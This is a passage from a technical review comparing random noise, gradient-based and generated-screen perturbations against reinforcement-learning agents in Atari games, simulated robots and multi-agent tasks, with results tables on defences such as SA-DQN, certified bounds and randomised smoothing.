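Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four of these changes again on their own DQN agents in Pong and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. They also tested DMBP, a defence that tries to reconstruct the true screen before the agent sees it. DMBP uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Without perturbations, the DQN scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

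| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, with DMBP | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 20 | 23 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | 20 | 18 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 27.2 |

In Pong, simple changes made an undefended agent fail completely. In Freeway, the agent lost between 22 and 47 percent of its return, so the damage depends heavily on the game. DMBP recovered most of the Pong score. After additional training on rotated and shifted screens, it also handled larger changes, scoring 20 under a 3-degree rotation.

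Sun and colleagues dispute that the larger changes are imperceptible. They show that people can easily see the 3-degree rotation in Pong, which moves the corners of the screen by about three pixels. They also point out that rotating or shifting the whole screen leaves the ball in the same position relative to the paddles. A person would play as before, so an agent whose performance collapses must depend on the absolute positions of objects on the screen.

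Their LPIPS measurements also weaken the claim that simple changes are harder to notice than gradient-based ones. In Freeway, PGD perturbations of one grey level had a distance of 0.002, compared with 0.035 for the 1-degree rotation and 0.35 for blur. Perturbations of one grey level reduced an ordinary DQN's Freeway return to zero in the CAR-DQN experiments, while blur left Sun and colleagues' agent with more than half of its return. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations in Korkmaz's 2023 study had a distance of 0.61 in Pong, which suggests they were far larger than necessary. Smaller ones might have been harder to notice than the simple changes.

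### How often generated screens change the action

Sun and colleagues' main contribution is an attack called SHIFT, which replaces the screen with a realistic but false one. They train a diffusion model on normal play to generate the next screen from the four preceding steps. During an attack, they use gradients to steer the generated image towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network keeps the image realistic.

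One version, SHIFT-O, bases each image on what really happened and might add a car to the road in Freeway. The other, SHIFT-I, bases each image on the false screens the agent has already seen, so it can build up a sequence in which the road looks clear while a real car is about to hit the agent.

They also measured the deviation rate, which is their name for the action-change rate. The table gives results for a Freeway agent protected by DP-DQN, another defence that uses a diffusion model, averaged over ten runs:

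| Perturbation | Deviation rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 grey level | 3.5% | 30.0 |
| PGD, 15 grey levels | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| PA-AD, 15 grey levels | 10.3% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 22.1% | 26.8 |
| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

PGD changes nearly all of an undefended DQN's actions, but it changed very few here because the defence removes most small pixel changes. Making the PGD perturbations 15 times larger didn't make them more effective. Rotations, shifts and generated screens changed actions far more often. On an undefended DQN in Pong, SHIFT-O changed the action at 90 percent of steps and reduced the score to −21. With DMBP, it changed the action at 47 percent of steps and the score was −14.

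In Freeway, the perturbation that changed more actions again did not lower the return more. Rotation changed 26.9 percent of actions and SHIFT-O 22.8 percent, but the agent's return was 27.2 under rotation and 21.8 under SHIFT-O. Rotation does not target particular actions, while SHIFT-O steers the agent towards actions with low Q-values, so the changes SHIFT-O caused were probably more harmful on average. PA-AD is also designed to lower the return, but it changed only a tenth of the defended agent's actions and reduced the return only slightly.

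## Noise and gradient perturbations when actions are continuous

An agent that controls a robot usually outputs a list of numbers, such as the torque for each joint. Almost any change to its observation alters these numbers slightly, so it is more useful to measure how far the action moves and whether the new action is worse than to count how many actions change. In simulated robots, the most effective gradient-based perturbations hurt performance far more than random noise with the same size limit, but some others hurt it no more than noise does.

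### How far the action moves

PPO agents for such tasks usually draw the action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean, μ(s), and a covariance matrix Σ describes the random variation around it. Other agents, such as those trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), output a single action. The best action here is the mean or that single output. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value, as estimated by a network called the critic. This action is often too extreme for a small perturbation to produce, so attackers use the critic to look for the worst action that a small perturbation can produce.

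The linear model for margins also works for the command to one motor, with the weights now being the slopes of that command with respect to each input. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the worst perturbation within an l-infinity budget moves the command about 1.4√d times as far as uniform noise typically does. The table applies this to five standard robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo:

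| Robot | Inputs | Motors | Worst perturbation relative to noise, one motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 6 | 5.7 |
| HalfCheetah (runs in a plane) | 17 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 8 | 15 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 27 |

For an Atari-sized input, the ratio would be 232. The difference is smaller for the whole action than for one motor, because noise disturbs every motor at once and a single perturbation is rarely the worst for all of them.

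A continuous policy lacks the gap between Q-values that keeps small noise from changing a DQN's action, so some of any noise reaches the motors. Small shifts in the action tend to do little harm, though. If the Q-value peaks smoothly at the chosen action, the loss in Q-value grows with the square of the shift, so a shift 5.7 times as large reduces the Q-value by about 32 times as much.

### The maximal action difference attack

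In their 2020 work on perturbed observations, Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. It searches the allowed observations for the one whose action distribution differs most from the clean one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, this is

KL = ½ × (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where ŝ is the perturbed observation. If the motors vary independently, the formula squares each motor's shift, divides it by that motor's variance and adds up the results. A shift of 0.1 therefore counts 25 times as much for a motor with a standard deviation of 0.1 as for one with 0.5. For a policy that outputs a single action, Zhang and colleagues replace Σ with the identity matrix, which leaves the plain squared distance.

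The difference in actions is smallest at the clean observation, so the gradient there is zero and a single FGSM step leaves the observation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds a little random noise to every gradient step.

MAD does not use reward. In the linear model, the perturbations δ and −δ move the action equally far in opposite directions, so they score the same under MAD, even if one makes the robot stumble and the other is harmless.

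### Passing the critic's gradient through the policy

A critic can supply the missing information about which direction is harmful. Starting from the true state s₀, the attack repeats the step

s_(k+1) = s_k − η × proj(∇Q(s₀, μ(s_k)))

where η is the step size, the gradient is with respect to s_k, and proj keeps the perturbation within the budget. The critic's slope shows which change in the action would lower the Q-value, and the policy's slope shows which change in the observation would produce it.

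The critic has to evaluate the action in the true state. The original version by Pattanaik and colleagues evaluated it in the perturbed state, so a low score could reflect a bad perturbed state rather than a bad action. For example, an observation that makes a walking robot appear to be falling may get a low score even if the robot's response is harmless. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

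PPO poses a further problem because its critic estimates only the value of a state, V(s), and not the value of each action. When Zhang and colleagues applied the critic attack to PPO, they had to search for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). Again, an observation with a low value does not necessarily lead the policy to choose a bad action. Their alternative, Robust Sarsa, trains a new Q-function from observations of the agent's behaviour. The training penalises Q-values that change sharply when the action changes slightly, because such a function would give misleading gradients.

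Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use three perturbations that separate the policy's sensitivity from the harmfulness of the direction. Their agent controls HalfCheetah and comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy together with a Q-function. All three perturbations have the same l2 length, η:

| Perturbation | Formula | Direction |
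|---|---|---|
| Random | x + η × u/‖u‖₂ | u is uniform noise |
| FGSM-style | x − η × g/‖g‖₂ | g is the gradient of ‖μ(x) − a‖², for a random target action a |
| Critic-based | x − η × g/‖g‖₂ | g is the gradient of Q(x, μ(x)), with the critic's own copy of x held fixed |

In the FGSM-style version, the target a is within 0.00005 of the current command for each motor, so it only sets a direction. The perturbation pushes the action in a random direction without changing inputs that the policy ignores. The critic-based version also determines which way the action should move.

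In the linear model, for a policy with 17 inputs and 6 motors, the l2 perturbation that moves the action farthest moves it only 1.7 to 4.1 times as far as random noise of the same length typically does. The ratio is 1.7 if the policy is equally sensitive to six input directions and 4.1 if it is sensitive to only one. Schott and colleagues test perturbation lengths from 0.01 to 0.2, mainly to compare ways of training agents.

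The critic's gradient may be a poor guide near a well-trained policy's action. SAC trains the policy to choose actions that the critic scores highly, so the gradient there can be close to zero. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length discards the information about how small it was.

### One sampled action or the whole distribution

Many gradient attacks on continuous policies draw one action from the clean policy and one from the perturbed policy, then try to increase the squared distance between them. Duan and colleagues argue that this misses most of the distribution. A robot prevented from taking one action can often take a neighbouring one that works almost as well, and in navigation there may be several good routes to the goal. Their distribution-aware PGD instead increases the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

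J = −ln ∫ √(π(a | ŝ) × π(a | s)) da

The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The attack starts from a slightly randomised observation because this objective also has zero gradient at the clean one.

Sampling can also make the steps of ordinary PGD cancel out. At the start, the two sampled actions differ only by chance, so the first step pushes the action in a random direction. The next step uses new samples and may push it in a different direction. FGSM avoids this problem by taking a single full-sized step, which may explain why it outperformed PGD in Duan and colleagues' navigation tasks.

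Their agents steer a simulated car by choosing its speed and steering angle. The table shows average rewards at ε = 0.1, with 50 steps for every method except FGSM:

| Perturbation | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| FGSM | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| EOTPGD | 21.0 | 40.3 | 7.1 |
| TPGD | 20.3 | 33.9 | 6.5 |
| Distribution-aware PGD | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |

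EOTPGD averages the gradient over several random samples, and it did more damage than PGD in every task. This supports the idea that sampling weakens PGD. TPGD, which in its original form maximises the KL divergence, did almost as much damage as the distribution-aware attack.

The choice between the two divergences may matter little. For normal distributions with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so their gradients have the same signs and distribution-aware PGD has the same objective as MAD. Duan and colleagues found the Bhattacharyya distance more effective than the KL divergence, which could be a real advantage only if the perturbation also changes the policy's covariance. They didn't test random noise, so their results don't show how much of the damage noise alone would have done.

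### Noise and gradient attacks on simulated robots

Two papers with many of the same researchers compare uniform noise with gradient attacks on PPO agents in MuJoCo: Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Both average the return over 50 episodes and measure perturbation size with the l-infinity norm. In the 2020 paper, the limit on perturbation size, ε, applies to normalised inputs, so ε = 0.15 allows each input to change by up to roughly 15 percent of its usual variation.

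| Paper and robot | ε | Clean | Noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| 2020, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| 2020, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| 2021, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 |
| 2021, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 |
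| 2021, HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 |
| 2021, Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 |

Robust Sarsa did the most damage in every row, although the 2021 paper favors it by reporting its best result over several settings. The ordinary critic attack was much weaker and did less damage than noise in three of the seven rows. A likely reason is that it relies on V(ŝ). Using gradients therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if the objective is poor.

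The number of inputs explains part of the pattern. HalfCheetah and Ant had the same budget, but HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and Ant has 111. Noise lowered HalfCheetah's return by 23 percent and Ant's by 7 percent, while MAD lowered them by 74 and 69 percent. In the 2020 paper, Hopper and Humanoid also had equal budgets. Noise lowered the return by 8 percent in Hopper, which has 11 inputs, and did not lower it in Humanoid. MAD lowered their returns by 52 and 78 percent.

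Walker2d doesn't fit this explanation. It has as many inputs and motors as HalfCheetah, yet MAD reduced its return hardly more than noise did, by 36 percent compared with 33 percent in 2021 and by about 3 percent each in 2020. The smaller budget can't be the whole reason, because Robust Sarsa found perturbations within that budget that reduced Walker2d's return by 70 to 80 percent. Moving the action as far as possible, as MAD does, didn't find them.

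The effect of noise also varies for reasons that neither paper explains. The two Hopper agents had nearly the same clean return and the same budget, but noise reduced one agent's return to 2,915 and the other's to 2,101. This gap is too large to come from chance differences between episodes.

The 2021 paper also tested Snooping, an attack that doesn't use the agent's gradients. It did more damage than noise on three of the four robots and reduced HalfCheetah's return to 1,637, slightly below MAD's result. Zhao and colleagues, however, had found that gradients taken from an imitation network were no better than noise in Atari games.

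### Why a robot can absorb some errors

A robot's policy observes the results of its last action and can correct an error at the next step. Suppose its position error follows

e_(t+1) = 0.9 × e_t + u_t

where u_t is the error that the perturbation adds at each step, and the controller removes a tenth of the existing error. If u_t is always 1, the position error builds up to 10. If u_t is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the position error typically stays around 2.3.

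This difference could explain why MAD and noise did similar damage to Walker2d. MAD doesn't favor one direction over its opposite, so it may push the action one way at one step and the other way at the next. Its errors are larger than those from noise, but they would then partly cancel in the same way. Robust Sarsa is designed to lower the Q-value, so it would keep pushing the action in whichever direction does that. The two papers report returns but not the size or direction of the action shifts, so this explanation remains untested for Walker2d.

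Whether an agent can recover from a perturbation also depends on the situation. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong perturbation in open terrain, but the same perturbation makes crossing the bridge almost impossible.

### Teams of agents with a safety limit

In a team, other agents can do some of the correcting. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested six agents that jointly control two simulated robot hands and turn two objects around. The team incurs a safety cost of 1 whenever a particular finger bends past a set limit. The table gives the reward and then the safety cost when the attacker perturbs three of the six agents with ε = 0.06. The critic-guided attack uses a critic that predicts safety costs, so the worst action here is the least safe one.

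| Training algorithm | Clean | Noise | MAD | Critic-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 507 / 98 | 528 / 123 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 615 / 0 | 624 / 19 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 626 / 16 | 630 / 21 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 532 / 40 | 547 / 42 |

Noise lowered the reward more than MAD did for all four algorithms. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, noise also caused the highest safety cost of the three perturbations, although the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes. The critic-guided attack was clearly more dangerous than noise only for the two algorithms whose safety costs were low without perturbation.

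Zhu and colleagues' published procedure starts the search from a perturbation of zero, where MAD's gradient is also zero. If the program followed this procedure exactly with a deterministic policy, MAD would never change the observation. Safety costs under MAD were often well above those without perturbations, so the program probably did something more, such as sampling the actions. Even so, the poor starting point could have made MAD weaker in this experiment than it should be.

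The three unperturbed agents can also compensate for their teammates' errors. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the team is exactly at a safety limit, the other agents can offset a small harmful change, provided their actions affect the safety cost. Their own attack, MinMax, accounts for this response when choosing target actions. Its safety-directed version raised the costs to 130, 21, 26 and 47, in the order of the table. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, these costs are almost the same as those under noise.

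When six agents jointly controlled a HalfCheetah, noise and MAD often reduced the reward sharply as the attacker perturbed more agents. So not every team tolerates noise as well as the hands did.

### Robots that see through a camera

The gap between noise and gradient attacks is wide again with camera images. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested Dreamer-family agents, which have an internal memory like DreamerV3's and learn to predict how the scene will change. The agents performed 10 robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and 10 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), using 64-by-64-pixel images.

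The table shows scores for two of the four agents, averaged over a range of l-infinity budgets and over single-step and ten-step attacks. A score of 1 is perfect. The divergence attack maximises the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed action distributions, as MAD does. The entropy attack makes the action more random, and the value attack lowers the critic's estimate of the state.

| Tasks and agent | Clean | Noise | Divergence | Entropy | Value |
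|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, R2-Dreamer | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| MetaWorld, Dreamer-InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| DMC, R2-Dreamer | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DMC, Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Noise lowered the scores by 7 to 14 points out of 100, and the gradient attacks lowered them by 39 to 60. This difference fits the prediction based on input size, since even a grey image of this kind has 4,096 pixels.

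The value attack was the most harmful of five gradient objectives in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, although a similar objective had worked poorly against PPO in MuJoCo. One possible reason is that a Dreamer agent's policy and critic use the same internal memory as input, so a perturbation that corrupts this memory to lower the value estimate also worsens the policy's actions.

*ARB4WM* also tests how well the agents recover when the attacker leaves some frames clean. These are R2-Dreamer's scores on four DMC tasks, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.12:

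| Frames perturbed | Noise | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When the attacker perturbed every fourth frame, the divergence attack did hardly more damage than noise. The three clean frames in between evidently gave the agent enough time to correct most of its error. Recovery was slower after a long attack. The divergence attack reduced the score to 0.69 when applied only to the first half of an episode and to 0.75 when applied only to the second half, so some of the early damage lasted after the perturbations had stopped.

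## What training on perturbations and averaging over noise change

Training a policy on random noise or gradient-based perturbations can make it less sensitive to both. Agents trained against gradient attacks mostly tolerate random noise, but an agent that tolerates random noise may still fail completely under a gradient attack. Averaging a policy's choices over many noisy copies of an observation guarantees that the averaged policy's action is stable under small perturbations. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original policy or to the return.

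### Retraining on noise and on FGSM

Kos and Song retrained their A3C Pong agent while perturbing every frame. They used either uniform noise, with a maximum β of 0.05 or 0.1, or FGSM, with ε of 0.001 or 0.005. Once an agent played well again, they froze its network and tested it under FGSM with ε of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

Retraining on random noise and retraining on FGSM perturbations both helped if the perturbations were large enough. Agents retrained on FGSM also resisted FGSM steps much larger or smaller than those used in retraining. Kos and Song think retraining on FGSM may work better than retraining on noise, but they call these results preliminary.

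In the linear model, random noise and FGSM must overcome the same margin to change the action, so a larger margin or a smaller gradient protects against both. This may explain why training with noise helps against FGSM. With 1,764 normally distributed weights, a policy whose action changes in only 1 percent of cases at β = 0.1 can withstand FGSM steps of up to about 0.004. If the action changed that rarely at β = 0.25, the policy could withstand steps of up to 0.01. Training with noise can therefore protect against FGSM, but only if the noise is many times larger than the FGSM step.

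Kos and Song describe testing the retrained agents on both noise and FGSM, but they show results only for FGSM, so it isn't clear whether training on FGSM protects against noise. They also didn't test a stronger gradient attack, and they warn that one based on optimisation might still succeed. An agent that withstands FGSM can still fail under a stronger attack, as the RADIAL agent in Pong did under PGD.

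Kos and Song also redrew their map of the actions chosen around a single frame for two retrained agents. The regions looked no smoother than before, and perhaps more fragmented. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the agents' better play. The map shows sampled actions, and sampling alone would make it more speckled if retraining made the policy less certain of its choice.

### State-adversarial training

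Mixing perturbed frames into the training of a DQN works badly. Zhang and colleagues perturbed half the frames during training and then tested the agents with ten-step PGD at 1/255, or one grey level. In Pong, the agent scored −21, the lowest possible score, under this attack and only 10.1 without it.

Their own method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual DQN training loss. For each state s, it starts from the best action a* on the clean observation and computes

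penalty(s) = max( max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

The inner maximum is the largest lead that any other action a can gain over a* on any allowed observation ŝ. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c, a small positive number, on every allowed observation.

It is impossible to check every allowed observation, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the inner maximum in two ways. One version of SA-DQN uses PGD to search for a bad observation, but may miss the worst one. The other uses convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds to calculate how far each output could move. This gives an upper bound on the inner maximum, which may be too high.

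Convex relaxation can also certify that an action won't change. If a* still ranks first after the calculation allows for the largest possible shift, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, first without an attack and then under ten-step PGD. The last column gives the share of actions certified in the convex version.

| Game | Half the frames perturbed | SA-DQN, PGD version | SA-DQN, convex version | Certified actions |
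|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

The PGD version had no certified actions in any game, even in Pong, where PGD didn't lower its score. The calculated limits may just be too loose for that network, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that a harmful perturbation exists.

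Every action in Pong had a certificate, so the certificates also guarantee the score. This rarely works in other games. In BankHeist, 98.4 percent of actions had a certificate, so an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about 16 without one. Changing just one of those could lead the game into states that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues say that a certified return is infeasible for most tasks.

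### Did Carlini–Wagner perturbations break a certificate?

In 2021, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner method to find perturbations below 1/255 that changed the actions of SA-DQN agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. Korkmaz concluded that the method can overcome the certified defence, but the action changes alone do not support a claim that strong.

A certificate guarantees that an action will not change, but only for one network, one observation and one perturbation budget. In the convex-relaxation version of Zhang and colleagues' method, more than half of the RoadRunner actions and 1.6 percent of the BankHeist actions had no certificate, so a perturbation that changes one of them violates no guarantee. The convex Freeway agent had a certificate for every action in the states it visited during evaluation, but not for other states, and the PGD version of that agent had no certificates.

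If the calculation is correct, no attack within the budget can change a certified action. If one did, there would be an error in the proof, the program or the arithmetic. To demonstrate this, an experimenter would have to certify a network's action on a particular observation and then change the action on that same observation with a perturbation within the budget. Korkmaz's result does show that training with SA-DQN doesn't make an agent immune at 1/255 in every state.

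### Sensitivity moves to broader patterns

Korkmaz also analyzed the minimal perturbations with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves. Low spatial frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high ones describe detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Korkmaz added up the energy of each perturbation at every frequency and averaged the results. Perturbations of SA-DQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than perturbations of ordinary agents did.

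This fits Korkmaz's later experiment, in which brightening the whole screen ruined the performance of an agent trained to resist small perturbations but barely affected an ordinary one. Uniform brightening has no fine detail, so training may have made the agents less sensitive to pixel-level patterns and more sensitive to broad ones.

In another test, Korkmaz blacked out one pixel at a time. If this changed the agent's action, the pixel's score was the resulting loss in Q-value, measured in the original state. Korkmaz then divided the sum of the scores by their l2 norm. If n pixels have the same nonzero score and the rest score zero, this ratio is √n.

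| Game | Ratio, ordinary agent | Ratio, SA-DQN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 |

In Pong, the ratios correspond to about 2,500 equally important pixels for the ordinary agent and 4 for the SA-DQN agent. These ratios don't measure the gradient, because blacking out a pixel is usually a far larger change than one grey level, and a pixel scores zero unless the action changes. The same ratio, applied to a margin's gradient, determines how much larger noise has to be than an FGSM perturbation to have the same effect. If the gradients of SA-DQN agents were as concentrated as their pixel scores, FGSM would lose most of its advantage over noise.

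### Directions from ordinary agents still work

A perturbation used on a trained agent can be computed on a different agent. In the 2022 study of high-sensitivity directions, Korkmaz computed a direction on an ordinary double DQN agent in one random state and added it to every observation of an SA-DQN agent. The table shows the impact.

| Game of the SA-DQN agent | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
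|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The SA-DQN agents tolerated Gaussian noise but not these directions, even though the directions came from a different network. In RoadRunner, a direction computed in CrazyClimber did more harm than one computed in RoadRunner itself. Korkmaz concludes that SA-DQN agents still rely on some of the same fragile patterns as ordinary agents.

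These results don't contradict the certificates either. Korkmaz chose the length of each perturbation so that noise of that length did little harm, but did not limit each pixel's change to 1/255. An agent can be stable when each pixel changes by at most that amount, one grey level, and still fail under a somewhat larger perturbation in a harmful direction.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing changes how the agent uses its network. The agent makes many copies of an observation, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, and lets the network choose an action for every copy. It then takes the action that wins most often. Suppose that action wins with probability p, which must be above one half, when the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The averaged policy then keeps the action under any perturbation with an l2 length below

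R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.1, a winning probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.13, and 0.99 gives 0.23.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If the observation is a distance R from the boundary, noise leaves the action unchanged with probability Φ(R/σ). A perturbation that moves the observation a distance r towards the boundary lowers this probability to Φ((R − r)/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. No other boundary shape with the same p lets a perturbation reduce the winning probability faster, so the guarantee holds for any network.

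Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far an image lies from the nearest error. It gives only an estimate for an ordinary network because the boundary may curve. Smoothing makes the distance a guarantee, but only for the smoothed policy. The original network may still choose a different action after a much smaller perturbation, so an agent that goes back to using it directly loses the guarantee.

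The guaranteed radius is small. A perturbation of length 0.23, spread evenly over all the pixels of an Atari input, changes each pixel by about a third of a grey level, while the noise typically changes each by many grey levels.

In an earlier experiment, Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Network Randomization*, 2019) passed each training image through a randomly chosen filter that altered its colours and textures. During play, the agent averaged its action probabilities over ten such filters. The filters aren't Gaussian noise, so the formula for R doesn't apply. The table gives results without an attack and under FGSM at ε = 0.01. CoinRun, a platform game, is scored by success rate, and DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze, is scored in points.

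| Task | Ordinary PPO | With random filters |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, small version | 100% / 61.5% | 100% / 88.0% |
| CoinRun, large version | 96.2% / 77.4% | 99.6% / 84.4% |
| DeepMind Lab | 352.5 / 163.5 | 368.0 / 184.0 |

The filters clearly helped in the small version of CoinRun, but in DeepMind Lab the agent still lost half of its score, while ordinary PPO lost 54 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of averaging.

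### Certified stability in a path-finding task

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, shows that a stable action can still be unsuccessful. Four agents share a PPO policy and must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid within 64 steps. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 window with three layers (obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal), or 75 numbers in total.

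Ahmed's first method, Adv-PPO, perturbs 30 percent of the training observations and penalises the policy if its action probabilities change under either PGD or uniform noise. It generates the perturbed observations using a fixed copy of the original policy. When the attack instead targeted the current policy during training, the policy soon collapsed into choosing nearly the same way every time. A second method adds MACER, a penalty that applies when the best action's lead over the others is too small under Gaussian noise.

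Ahmed tested the policies in 21 settings, with 30 episodes in each. Ten settings used FGSM or PGD, and the others used Gaussian noise, random extreme values or missing layers. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals. Ahmed measured certified action stability by calculating the radius R in 1,500 states with σ = 0.1, and plotted how the share of states with a guarantee falls as the required radius grows. The last column gives the average radius.

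| Training | Clean success | Average over 21 settings | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER added afterwards | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adv-PPO, with MACER added afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius had the lowest clean success rate and failed almost completely in its worst setting. Ahmed produced it by training a new network to imitate a finished Adv-PPO policy while rewarding stability. The new network then reached states that the original policy had never visited. It had no good example to copy there, and its actions, though stable, were often wrong.

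Its radius was also close to the highest value the test could give. Ahmed estimated p from 500 noise draws per state, at 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all 500 draws agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.986, which limits the radius to about 0.22.

These guarantees don't cover the attacks in the experiment. An FGSM step of 0.20 on 75 inputs can have an l2 length of up to 1.73, about 12 times the average radius of the best policy. Averaging also reduced clean success to about 65 percent for every policy, so Ahmed recommends using the trained network without averaging. The radius then still measures how smooth a policy is, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the policy in use.

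Ahmed attributes the ordinary policy's 2.5 percent success rate to FGSM at 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the PGD results. Under PGD at 0.20 with five random starts, that policy still succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for Adv-PPO and 82.5 percent with MACER. Either a single gradient step was far more harmful than PGD, or the 2.5 percent came from another setting, such as a missing layer. The policies rank in the same order under PGD, but the improvement over the ordinary policy is much smaller.

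### Defences that do more harm than the attack

The June 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues covers 192 combinations of six agents, three attacks plus a clean baseline, and seven defences plus no defence. The defences change the observation before it reaches the policy. The table gives the return averaged over attack budgets, as a share of the clean return without a defence. A negative value means the return had the opposite sign from the clean return.

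| Defence | DQN, landing, FGSM | SAC, landing, PGD | SAC, highway, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Median of the last five observations | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| One draw of Gaussian noise | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Clipping unusual values | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.32 |
| Replacing suspicious observations | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.15 |

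Clipping unusual values and replacing suspicious observations did far more damage than the attacks. These defences compare each observation with recent ones, so they can mistake a real, sudden change for an attack. An agent landing a spacecraft then acts on a false or outdated reading when accuracy matters most.

In the highway results, averaging recent observations cut the SAC agent's return almost in half, while FGSM didn't harm it. This contradicts Mohan and colleagues' description of averaging as consistently strong. The average of three steadily changing readings equals the reading from one step earlier, and that delay may matter more in traffic.

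The benchmark's Gaussian-noise defence is labelled randomised smoothing, but it adds a single draw of noise and doesn't take a vote over many draws, so it provides no certified radius.

### The cost in clean return

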